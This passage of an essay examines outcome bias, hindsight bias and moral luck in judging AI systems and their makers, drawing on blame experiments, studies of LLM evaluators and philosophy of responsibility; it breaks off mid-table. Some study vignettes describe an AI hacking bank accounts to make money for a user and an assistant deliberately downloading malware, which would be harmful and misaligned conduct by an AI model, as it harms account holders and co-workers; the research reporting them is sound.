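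Tesla's Full Self-Driving is an arrangement of this kind because it requires an attentive driver. If jurors react as these participants did, they may put too little blame on the system when the driver also failed to brake. Awad and colleagues therefore suggest that federal safety rules may be needed alongside or instead of lawsuits. But they combined blame with causal responsibility, and they averaged ratings of the car with ratings of the company, so their results cannot show whether people excused the machine, its maker or both.

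Participants blamed the human driver more than the machine, but they rated the two as equally competent. A belief that the machine was less able therefore does not explain the difference in blame. People who gave their ratings after reading about the crash rated both drivers lower, so confidence in the machine can fall as much as confidence in the human even when the human gets more of the blame.

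*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examined how blame depends on who made the decisions. In the main story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Carro and Lagnado varied how much the user had decided, and just over 50 people read each version. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

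| What the user chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| To make money, leaving the method to the AI | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it had chosen the illegal method, but blame did not rise further when it had also chosen the goal. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had performed the same action. People therefore hold AI systems responsible, but less than humans who do the same thing.

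In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the loss, despite its distance from the hacking. Including the developer reduced how much of the loss they attributed to the user, but not how much they attributed to the AI. An investigator who asks only about the machine and its user may therefore judge the user more harshly than one who also asks about the developer. The accounts lost money in every version, so we don't know whether people would judge a developer as severely if the bank had blocked the transfers.

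### Trust and fairness

People can lose trust in a system after it makes an error, even when it is the best one available. *The computer judge* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2021) summarises the best-known experiments on this, by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). Participants could earn money by predicting how well graduate applicants would do, and had to rely on forecasts from either a human or an algorithm. Some first saw how accurate the forecasts had been. The algorithm outperformed the human in every condition, but people who saw it make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, while seeing the human make mistakes had no such effect.

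This differs from outcome bias because a forecasting error is relevant evidence about a forecaster. The participants' mistake was to react to the algorithm's errors without giving enough weight to how often each forecaster erred. Publishing a system's errors could lead the public to make the same mistake if the company does not also publish the error rate of the human or system it would replace.

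A failure by one AI can also lower people's opinion of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. People generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. In their own experiments, Manoli and colleagues described an assistant that fell behind and deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse, disrupting its co-workers' work. In the comparison story, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

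In the first experiment, with about 720 people, a chatbot assistant's malicious act made participants expect more immoral behaviour from chatbot assistants in general. A human assistant's malicious act had a similar effect on views of human assistants. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The AI's act worsened views of all AIs, but the human's act did not change views of all humans. The malicious act and the damage always occurred together, so the experiments do not show which of them changed people's attitudes.

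Some generalisation is sensible. An error by one driverless taxi is good evidence about other cars with the same software, but much weaker evidence about a different company's cars. If people generalise to all AIs, a careful maker will lose trust because of a careless competitor's accident.

People also judge a system by what it does for them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about an algorithm that would decide who got access to exclusive tasks, which often pay more. The workers saw a table of its error rates for different demographic groups, then a pass or fail result that the researchers had assigned at random. Those who passed thought the algorithm was fairer. The result affected their judgments more than whether the error rates were similar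 across groups or very unequal. One result adds little evidence to the error rates the workers had already seen, even though those who failed may have felt sure they deserved to pass and so seen the result as an error.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found a similar pattern among 329 German university students who received topics for their courses. The allocation process was always the same, but some students heard that an AI had chosen their topic and others that their lecturer had. This made no difference to their trust, satisfaction, outrage or sense of fairness, and neither did telling them that the process was fair. All four were strongly associated with how much students liked their topic. This association is weaker evidence than the randomised result from Wang and colleagues, because the students rated their own outcomes, and a student in a good mood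 might have rated everything more favourably. Both studies still suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of how carefully an AI system makes decisions.

### Language models as evaluators

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other AI systems, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The grading model may read a full log of the task, including how it ended. If it marks down a sound decision because bad luck led to a bad outcome, this bias could affect thousands of evaluations.

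Broad tests of bias in language models have mostly not covered outcome bias or hindsight bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight other biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory and representativeness. It used 220 types of scenario and collected over 2.8 million responses. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of responses fitted the bias under test, depending on the model and the situation. Of the eight, overattribution is the closest to an incident reviewer's problem. It means explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances may be the cause. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made overattribution up to 8.8% worse, so a longer incident report will not necessarily be judged more fairly.

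Research on model judges has focused on features of the answers they grade, such as length, position and whether the judge wrote the answer itself. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for unknown biases. It rewrites wrong answers to trigger a suspected bias, then checks whether the judge chooses them more often. On a harder benchmark made with this method, four out of five leading models did no better than guessing. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and each has a correct answer but no later outcome that could depend on luck.

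The evidence on hindsight is more direct. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites work by Almeida and colleagues (2024), who gave language models the experiments that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people. Knowing the outcome affected the models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's. Those models are now several generations old, and they were judging humans in short stories rather than grading an AI system's work.

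Nakayashiki's own experiment, from October 2026, used 11 recent models and separated luck from the quality of a decision. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent had two tools. The better one had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The agent used one of them, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the lesson, the full record and the last result before choosing a tool for the next run.

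When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure switched to the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. All of them could see from the record that the tool they switched to was worse. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no such effect. Six models were clearly affected, while any effect on the other five, from Anthropic and OpenAI, was small.

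Some of this switching may have been reasonable. When the record had no information about whether failures were independent, a recent failure could have meant that the tool had developed a fault. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those cases. It was 4 points when the record described failures as independent one-off events, and only this smaller effect is clearly a mistake.

The instructions for writing lessons also seem to affect switching. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory, which uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure. The failure prompt asks for recovery procedures, which encourages the model to find something to change. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced switching from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one prompt for both outcomes, and allowing the model to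 say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Incident report forms that require a corrective action may put the same pressure on human reviewers.

### A direct test of outcome bias

Nakayashiki measured what a model chose next, not the grade it would give the earlier decision. There appears to be no published test in which current models grade the same decision by an AI system with different endings and all the relevant probabilities supplied. Such a test would be fairly simple:

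1. Collect records of sound and unsound decisions, using a standard set in advance. State the probability of each result and explain that chance alone determined which one occurred.
2. Make three versions of each record that differ only in the ending. One ends well, one ends badly and one stops before the outcome.
3. Have the model grade each version several times, always in a new session, so that it cannot compare the versions and random variation in its grades averages out.

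The outcome effect is the average difference in score between good and bad endings. Researchers should compare it with the quality effect, which is the average difference in score between sound and unsound decisions with the same ending. Suppose sound decisions score 80 out of 100 when they end well and 68 when they end badly, while unsound ones score 45 and 33. The outcome effect is 12 points and the quality effect is 35. The evaluator is biased, but it still ranks an unlucky sound decision (68) above a lucky unsound one (45). If the outcome effect were larger than the quality effect, it would rank the lucky unsound decision higher.

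A fourth version should include bad news unrelated to the decision. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant details, especially negative ones, can significantly shift models' moral judgements. Without this version, researchers could mistake a general reaction to unpleasant text for outcome bias. They should also ask separately whether the system decided well, whether its maker took enough care and whether someone should keep using it, since the outcome may affect only some answers. Human reviewers could grade the same records for comparison.

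Testing models for bias need not cost much. Nakayashiki's experiment used over 120,000 requests to models and cost $543. If a model turned out to be biased, its operator could delete the ending from each log before grading, which is rarely possible with human reviewers who have already heard about the accident. But this would also remove any evidence in the ending of a fault in the system.

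## When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad process

A bad outcome can be evidence of a fault because reviewers rarely see everything that led to it. They may have a damaged car and a statement from its maker, but no record of what the software detected or which warnings the engineers read. Careless makers cause more harm on average than careful ones, so a harm gives a reviewer some reason to suspect carelessness. This argument for considering outcomes does not depend on whether unlucky people deserve more blame.

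Baron and Hershey, who ran the original bypass experiment, accept this defence, particularly when the decision-maker has a motive to hide what they knew. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) gives the general rule that an outcome is a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge.

In a reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) objected that their case rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that since A leads to B, and B happened, A must have happened too. The objection fails because a bad outcome only has to make a bad decision more likely, not prove one. It does so whenever bad decisions end badly more often than good ones.

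In *Finding Error*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2003) sets two conditions for using an outcome to judge what someone else knew. The person must have been in a position to know about the danger, and must now be unable or unwilling to tell everything they knew. Manufacturers often meet both conditions. When a product injures someone, a court should raise its estimate of how dangerous the product is. Since the manufacturer probably understood the product better than the court does, the court should also think it more likely that the manufacturer knew of the danger.

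Sanchirico illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls, one with 75 red balls and the other with 25. A coin toss decides which urn to use. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it and put back, and a second group has to guess the ball's colour. The second group should put the chance of red at 50%. Then everyone sees another ball drawn from the same urn, and it is red. The mostly red urn is now 75% likely, so the chance that the first group saw red rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If a red ball stands for a warning, the second group has learned from a later event that an earlier warning was more likely than it had thought. If the first group had shown the second group the first ball, the later draw would have added no information about that ball.

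Courts disagree about this kind of inference. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case about a police officer who shot an unarmed driver for reaching into his coat. Most of the judges thought the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help jurors decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account. It would have been much less useful as evidence if there had been a clear video of the movement.

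### A worked example

Suppose half the makers of a certain kind of AI system are careful, and their systems make one error in 10,000 uses, while the other half are careless, and their systems make one error in 1,000. In both groups, one error in 100 hurts someone. A reviewer learns that one of these systems hurt someone the only time a customer used it, and knows nothing else about its maker.

Bayes' rule shows how far this should change the reviewer's mind:

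odds of carelessness after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence from a careless maker ÷ probability of the evidence from a careful maker)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. The probability of harm in one use is 1 in 100,000 if the maker was careless and 1 in a million if the maker was careful, so the ratio is 10. The reviewer started with odds of 1 to 1 and should end with odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91% that the maker was careless.

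Now suppose the reviewer knew about the error before hearing whether it hurt anyone. The error is also ten times as likely from a careless maker, so the reviewer should already put the probability that the maker is careless at 91%. Once an error has happened, the chance of harm is 1 in 100 for both kinds of maker, so the likelihood ratio for the harm is 1 and the probability should stay at 91%. A reviewer who raises it again after hearing about the injury is counting the error twice.

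This changes if careless makers' errors are also more dangerous, perhaps because these makers leave out safeguards that limit the damage. If one in 20 of their errors hurts someone, compared with one in 100 for careful makers, each of their errors is five times as likely to cause harm. The odds that the maker was careless then rise from 10 to 1 to 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

Harm can also be evidence that the maker was careful. Suppose only careful makers sell to intensive care wards, where one error in 10 hurts a patient, while careless makers sell to settings where one in 100 does. If the odds that a maker was careless were 10 to 1 after an error, learning that the error hurt someone should lower them to even. A reviewer who assumes that harm always points to carelessness would be unfair to companies that take on dangerous work.

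### Do the experiments show a mistake?

If outcomes can be evidence, some of the people in the bias experiments may have been reasoning well. The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that it is often rational to raise one's estimate of how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

One of Hedden's reasons is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence. A mock juror may read expert testimony about a dangerous stretch of railway, but a long-serving employee has seen things that no briefing could include. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. So if a train did derail, the evidence the juror has not seen probably pointed towards a derailment.

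The other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines an analyst with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives a 99.9% chance of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is probably right. The outcome therefore gives the analyst a better idea of what the original data supported.

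Hedden accepts that people can adjust their judgements too far after learning an outcome, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But if some adjustment is correct, hiding outcomes from jurors could make their judgements worse. Sanchirico adds that jurors might adjust less than they rationally should, in which case an irrational bias in the same direction would bring them closer to the right answer.

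Sanchirico considers it plainly irrational to use an outcome when estimating what you would have thought without knowing it. A forum post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, argues that doing so can be reasonable for people who trust their judgement but are unsure exactly what they think. Hedden's point about uncertain evidence supports the same conclusion.

Gerken (2024), replying to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases and argues that psychologists often recognise Hedden's points and design their studies around them. Baron and Hershey, for example, tried to tell participants everything the decision-maker knew. Sanchirico doubts that they fully succeeded in the medical cases, but this doubt hardly applies to the roulette bets, where nobody can know more than the odds.

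The evidence for hindsight bias is more open to Hedden's argument. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the flood changed people's estimates of the risk much less when they saw both endings, and they treat this as a sign of bias. However, people who compare two otherwise identical farms can see that the risk was the same at both, so a flood at one is equally good evidence about the other. Someone who reads only about the flood should raise their estimate a little. For example, a reader who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25% should start at 15% and move to about 22% after a flood. An experiment shows bias only if people change their estimates more than they should, which is easiest to establish when they have a reliable figure for the risk. Participants who knew the bypass operation's death rate still rated the decision much lower when the patient died, so Hedden's argument does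 not justify their ratings.

### When harm should change a reviewer's mind

In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for a harm has two parts. One compares how often careless and careful makers' systems err, and the other compares how often their errors hurt someone. What a reviewer should learn from a harm depends on which of these the reviewer has already taken into account. It should change the reviewer's view in three situations:

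- **The errors are hidden.** The harm reveals that an error probably occurred, so both parts of the ratio count.
- **The severity is unknown.** The reviewer knows about the error but not how dangerous this maker's errors tend to be. Only the comparison of danger still counts.
- **The reviewer's model of the risk may be wrong.** Suppose a reviewer accepts a maker's estimate that one error in 100 hurts someone, but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is one in five. If the first known error hurts someone, the chance that the estimate is wrong rises to 69%.

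A maker can test thoroughly and still miss a danger, so a wrong risk estimate does not prove carelessness. Wittlin separates two steps in reasoning from a bad outcome to a bad process. The outcome must be evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the wrong estimate must be evidence that whoever made it was unreasonable. A reviewer with good grounds for only the first step should correct the estimate without thinking worse of the maker.

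Outcomes also cannot show how much risk is acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who looks after his children's savings and bets half the money on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing the bet, and everyone knows it. The result has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. Similarly, if a company releases a medical system with an accurately measured risk, a patient's death is not evidence about whether that risk was worth taking.

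### Systems with and without complete logs

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses. It suggests ten times the right dose, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient becomes seriously ill. If the hospital has a complete log of every suggestion, the patient data behind it and every correction by a pharmacist, a reviewer can find this error and count all the others, including overdoses that a pharmacist caught in time. The patient's illness then adds little to the log's evidence of how reliable the system is.

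Even if a hospital already logs an AI system's dosing errors, harm to a patient could show that those errors are more dangerous than the system's maker assumed, for instance because overdoses get past nurses more often than expected. It could also show that the hospital defines errors too narrowly. Suppose the log marks a dose as correct when it suits the patient's weight, but the patient has a kidney disease that the system ignores. The log would contain no error, and the harm might be the first sign of the problem.

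To judge how carefully the maker developed the system, a reviewer needs the test results, internal warnings and reasons for the release, as well as the log of outputs. Hedden's point about uncertain evidence applies even when all of these are available. If engineers disagreed about whether an odd test result was a real fault or a quirk of the test, a later injury of the same kind is some evidence that the fault was real. It does not settle whether the engineers should have recognised the fault at the time.

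Without logs, the reviewer may not know whether the system suggested the wrong dose or the nurse misread the right one. The illness is then some evidence that the system erred, and therefore some evidence that the maker was careless. It would be a mistake to ignore that evidence just because outcomes can bias people. If the maker could have kept logs and chose not to, ignoring the harm would also reward the maker for leaving the reviewer with no other evidence.

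A further objection concerns incentives. Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, argues that even courts that update rationally should disregard outcomes in most cases, because using them skews findings of fault and distorts the incentive to follow the law. One exception is when the outcome could count either for or against the defendant. In a typical accident case it can only count against the defendant, because without an accident there is no lawsuit. Another exception is when the law otherwise gives people too little reason to comply. In *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, Pelled adds that where precautions are not very effective, uncertainty about what a court will find already pushes people to take too much care, and counting the accident as evidence makes this worse. An incident reviewer who only wants to find a fault, and imposes no penalty,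 has less reason to worry about these incentive effects.

### One harm, or none

A single harm is usually weak evidence of a bad process, even when it is relevant. In Wittlin's illustration, three-quarters of bad decisions and a quarter of good ones end badly. If half of all decisions are bad, a bad ending raises the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%, leaving a one in four chance that it was good.

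The 91% in the worked example also depends on favourable assumptions. If only 5% of makers are careless, the same harm raises the probability of carelessness to 34%. The evidence is also weaker when some harm has nothing to do with errors. If half of makers are careless and one use in 100,000 ends in such harm for either kind of maker, the probability falls to 65%.

A reviewer can also count the harm twice by choosing the wrong starting figure. Someone who has investigated many accidents may remember that 91% of the makers were careless. But that figure comes only from cases where harm occurred, so it already takes the harm into account. Multiplying the odds by ten again would wrongly give 99%.

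The number of uses matters even more. The table shows the probability that a maker is careless after exactly one harm and after none. As in the worked example, half of makers are careless and one error in 100 hurts someone. The other assumptions are that uses are independent and that the reviewer hears of every harm.

| Uses | After one harm | After no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 48% |
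| 100,000 | 80% | 29% |
| 250,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If a system causes one harm in a million uses, that is good evidence that its maker was careful, because a careless maker's system would have caused about ten harms. One harm in only 10,000 uses is strong evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who knows about the harm but not the number of uses therefore cannot tell whether to think better or worse of the maker.

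When a system has been used only a little, the absence of harm is almost no evidence that its maker was careful. After 10,000 harmless uses, the probability that the maker was careless falls only from 50% to 48%, because even a careless maker's system would cause no harm in that many uses about 90% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if some harms go unreported. If the reviewer hears of only one harm in ten, 100,000 uses without a reported harm are no stronger evidence than 10,000 uses with full reporting.

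## Whether luck in results changes what people deserve

A harm can be useful evidence when a reviewer does not know how careful a company was. But suppose the reviewer already knows that two companies skipped the same safety test for the same reason and released cars with the same fault. One company's car killed a pedestrian at a junction, while the other's drove through an empty junction. The death adds no evidence about how careful either company was. Some philosophers think the first company's managers still deserve more blame, and others think both sets of managers deserve the same blame. If the first group of philosophers is right, some of what psychologists call outcome bias may be sound moral judgement.

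### The control principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 article, to which Thomas Nagel replied. Both challenged the idea, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, that luck cannot make anyone morally better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this idea the *control principle*, the claim that we can judge people morally only for what was within their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither could control. The principle fits how we treat ordinary excuses. If a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her when you learn that someone pushed her.

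In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no emergency arises, he need blame himself only slightly. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road. Nagel makes the same point about a reckless driver who goes through a red light and will hit a pedestrian only if one happens to be there.

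Two such drivers, one lucky and one unlucky, give rise to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Blame should depend only on what was within a person's control.
2. The drivers differ only in whether a child ran out, which neither of them controlled.
3. The driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

The example stipulates the second claim, so nobody can sensibly reject it. Anyone who accepts the third claim believes in *resultant moral luck*, the idea that people who acted alike can deserve different amounts of blame because their actions happened to have different results. They must give up the control principle, at least for results.

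Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we seem to multiply a person's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A driver who is not at fault then deserves no blame however terrible the accident, while a driver who is slightly at fault can deserve a lot of blame if the accident is serious. Nagel also argues that these judgements are more than an emotional reaction to a death, because we can make them before we know the outcome. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that doing so was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not.

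The control principle is hard to apply consistently, because luck affects much more than results. It also affects the situations people face (circumstantial luck), the characters they have (constitutive luck) and the causes of their choices (causal luck). Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. Similarly, a developer that tested its product thoroughly may never have had a rival racing it to market. If we can blame people only for what luck did not influence, we may not be able to blame them for anything. Nagel thought the problem had no solution. Philosophers who think luck in results should not affect blame must therefore exclude the other kinds of luck too, or explain why those can affect it.

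### Equal blame for equal conduct

One way to deny resultant moral luck is to explain why it seems to exist. Norvin Richards and others argue that successful and failed murderers may deserve the same treatment, and that we treat them differently only because success is evidence of a serious plan. This explanation works less well for the driver with bad brakes. We already know he skipped the check, so the child's death is no further evidence of his carelessness, but many people still feel he is more to blame than if he had hit no one.

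Michael Zimmerman accepts that the two drivers differ but denies that they deserve different amounts of blame. He separates the *scope* of responsibility, meaning what a person is responsible for, from its *degree*, meaning how responsible the person is. *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* describes two people who shoot at a target, knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One shooter's bullet kills a girl who appears out of the bushes, and the other's hits only the target. On Zimmerman's view, the first shooter is to blame for more things, including a death, but both are to blame to the same degree because they took the same risk. An incident report could likewise record that one company is responsible for a death and another is not, while giving both the same grade for conduct.

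The obvious difficulty is explaining why being to blame for one more thing doesn't make a person more to blame. Someone who tells two lies is usually more to blame than someone who tells one. A defender of Zimmerman can answer that the second lie involved a second choice, while the shooter who killed the girl made no choice that the other shooter didn't make. That seems a good answer, but it assumes that blame depends only on choices, which believers in moral luck reject.

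Zimmerman also extends the distinction to luck in circumstances. Suppose George kills Henry after Henry insults him. Georg would have killed Henrik for the same reason, but Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman holds that Georg is as responsible as George, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible for. This position is unusually consistent, but it implies that all of us are to blame for what we would have done in situations we never faced.

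In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman objects to this with a story about Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If Charles lost his job, he would go to a casino and lose the family's savings. He keeps his job, but an angel tells his wife Jan what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered, since he has done nothing and thinks such gambling is wrong. Hartman concludes that Charles does not deserve the blame, or at least not as much as a man who really lost the savings. Similarly, a reviewer who fully accepted Zimmerman's view would have to blame a company for tests it would have skipped under a tighter deadline, even though no investigation could establish that it would have skipped them.

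According to Hartman, the most popular view is that luck in circumstances and character can affect how much blame a person deserves, but luck in results cannot.

Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The case against moral luck*, begin with the apparent moral difference between reckless driving and reckless driving that kills someone. They argue against resultant moral luck, the idea that luck in results affects how blameworthy people are, partly by separating blame from related matters such as punishment. How severely to punish someone may depend on deterrence and prevention as well as on blame. If so, a heavier sentence for the driver who killed someone does not show that he is more blameworthy.

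In a later article, David Enoch compares moral judgement with judging whether a choice was rational. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we can assess her choice by the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch argues that we could judge people morally in the same way, and have reason to, because how well someone chose predicts their future behaviour better than how one choice turned out. This is close to the practical case for judging AI systems by error rates. But something that predicts people's behaviour well may not be a good measure of what they deserve, so Enoch's argument also needs the claim that moral and rational judgement work alike.

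### More blame for worse results

Hartman defends resultant moral luck without relying on the feeling that the driver who killed someone is worse, because the dispute is about whether to trust that feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main argument, which compares three would-be murderers with the same plan:

- Sneezy sneezes at the crucial moment and never pulls the trigger.
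- Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet.
- Bulls-Eye fires and kills her target.

Most philosophers accept that luck in circumstances can affect blame, so Hartman thinks they should agree that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, since the two people in each pair had the same intentions and only chance separated them. Hartman concludes by analogy that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

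Critics can reply that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy, because Sneezy had fully decided to kill. Luck in circumstances seems to matter more in cases like the camp officer's, where a different life would have led to different choices, but those cases are less like the case of the bullet that hits a bird. Eduardo Rivera-López replies instead that we have to tolerate luck in circumstances because we could not blame anyone without it, but we can easily do without luck in results. Hartman answers that this assumes, without argument, that we should accept moral luck only where we need it.

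The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that luck must matter everywhere or nowhere. Hartman, who shares Moore's conclusion, admits that this merely restates what Moore has to prove. Moore also argues from our reactions. We resent people more when they harm someone, and feel guiltier when we do it ourselves, and Moore thinks the best explanation is that harm makes people more blameworthy. People usually resist this conclusion because it seems unfair, but Hartman argues in another article that fairness does not require us to remove luck from praise and blame.

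Michael Otsuka's version is the easiest to apply to developers. Otsuka holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame, for example by driving carefully. Once they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, however, they deserve more blame if it ends badly. On this view, a careful company would never be to blame for an accident, while a careless one would risk deserving more blame as well as endangering other people. This explains why blaming people for bad luck seems less unfair when they were careless than when they were careful. It does not explain why two companies that took the same risk should deserve different amounts of blame, and Zimmerman could say that only the scope of their responsibility differs.

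Matthew Talbert's argument against resultant moral luck is especially useful when several people contribute to an accident. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other, it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. Talbert thinks it implausible that we must settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are. He concludes that the size of their contribution does not affect how much blame they deserve, and that the death does not either, since it could matter only through their contribution to it. If Talbert is right, a reviewer could assess the carelessness of a sensor supplier, a software team and a remote operator without working out how much each contributed to a crash.

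Hartman and Moore have shown that their opponents need a reason to treat luck in results differently from luck in circumstances. But they have not explained as clearly how the chance presence of a bird or a child in the road could make someone more at fault. If we consider only blame, the case for blaming equally careless people equally seems stronger.

### What people owe after causing harm

Even if both drivers are equally to blame, they need not behave in the same way afterwards. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel more than a bystander's sadness, and may want to do something for the family. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think less of him if he said the accident had nothing to do with him.

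Susan Wolf believes there is a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even those one is not to blame for. She compares it to generosity because it involves giving more than justice requires. If two drivers are equally careless but only one kills a child, that driver should respond differently from the other. On this view, we mistake that difference in what they should do for a difference in what they deserve.

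Wolf's idea also explains how a harm can lead to more blame even if luck in results does not change what people deserve. Suppose the company whose car killed the pedestrian refuses to speak to the family or hides its test records. It then deserves more blame than the lucky company because it has done something else wrong, which was within its control. It was still unlucky to face that situation, and we do not know whether the other company would have behaved better.

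Critics doubt that the distinction between response and blame holds for careless drivers. Moore argues that once we agree such a driver should blame himself more after a death, we have no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Darren Domsky adds that Wolf's description is incomplete, because we also judge the driver more blameworthy. Wolf's account is stronger when the driver did nothing wrong. Nagel agrees that such a driver will feel terrible but will have nothing to reproach himself for.

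Williams drew a broader conclusion from cases in which luck seems to justify a decision, such as that of a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art and whose choice is justified only if he succeeds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* presents the result as a dilemma in which either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the highest kind of value. Williams later chose the second option, on which morality can stay free of luck but is only one part of the wider question of how to live. Someone who agrees could hold that two careless developers are morally equal and still think that the one whose system killed somebody has more to regret.

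### Leaving punishment to chance

Many legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the victim survived only by luck. If the two offenders are equally blameworthy, this looks unfair. To test this, David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagined a court that makes every convicted would-be murderer draw a straw. Those who draw a short straw get the severe penalty and the rest get the mild one. Their sentences differ, but they all faced the same risk of the severe penalty.

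Lewis argued that existing practice is a disguised lottery of this kind. The bullet's path determines the sentence, as the straw would in an open lottery, and the chance of a severe sentence matches the chance that the victim dies. The disguised lottery is therefore as just as an open one would be, though Lewis did not settle whether an open one would be just. Anyone who finds it outrageous to draw straws for a prison sentence has to explain why it is better for the sentence to depend on the bullet's path.

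The same test works for fines. Suppose two companies each skip a safety check and so create a 1% risk of killing someone. A regulator that charges $100 million after a death, and nothing otherwise, imposes an average penalty of $1 million on each. It could get the same average by fining each company $1 million immediately, or by making each draw one of 100 tickets and charging $100 million for the losing one. Most people would find the ticket draw absurd, although it gives each company the same chance of a $100 million fine as the rule that depends on a death.

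Penalizing companies only when harm occurs has the advantage that nobody has to know the odds. A company that creates a 5% risk of harm is automatically five times as likely to be penalized as one that creates a 1% risk. A regulator with reliable error rates and estimates of severity has less need for this method, because it can base the penalty on the risk itself.

There are also practical reasons to punish harm more severely. Henning Jensen accepts that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally culpable, but argues that because everyone takes some risks, blaming people fully for every careless act would set a standard ordinary people could not meet. This is a serious objection to punishing a driver for each lapse of attention, but a weaker one to penalising a company that can log its errors and employ people to fix them. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in US states, has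 already moved away from results by setting the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

### Whether most people believe in moral luck

Nagel's puzzle assumes that ordinary people think the unlucky driver is more blameworthy. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery tested this by showing people both endings of a story. In one story, based on a situation Nagel also used, two mothers each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, but Beth's is fine. In the other, two toymakers buy paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and neither has it tested. John's paint contains lead and three children die, while Frank's is safe. The table shows how many participants gave both people in a story the same rating.

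| Judgement | Mothers (95 participants) | Toymakers (320 participants) |
|---|---|---|
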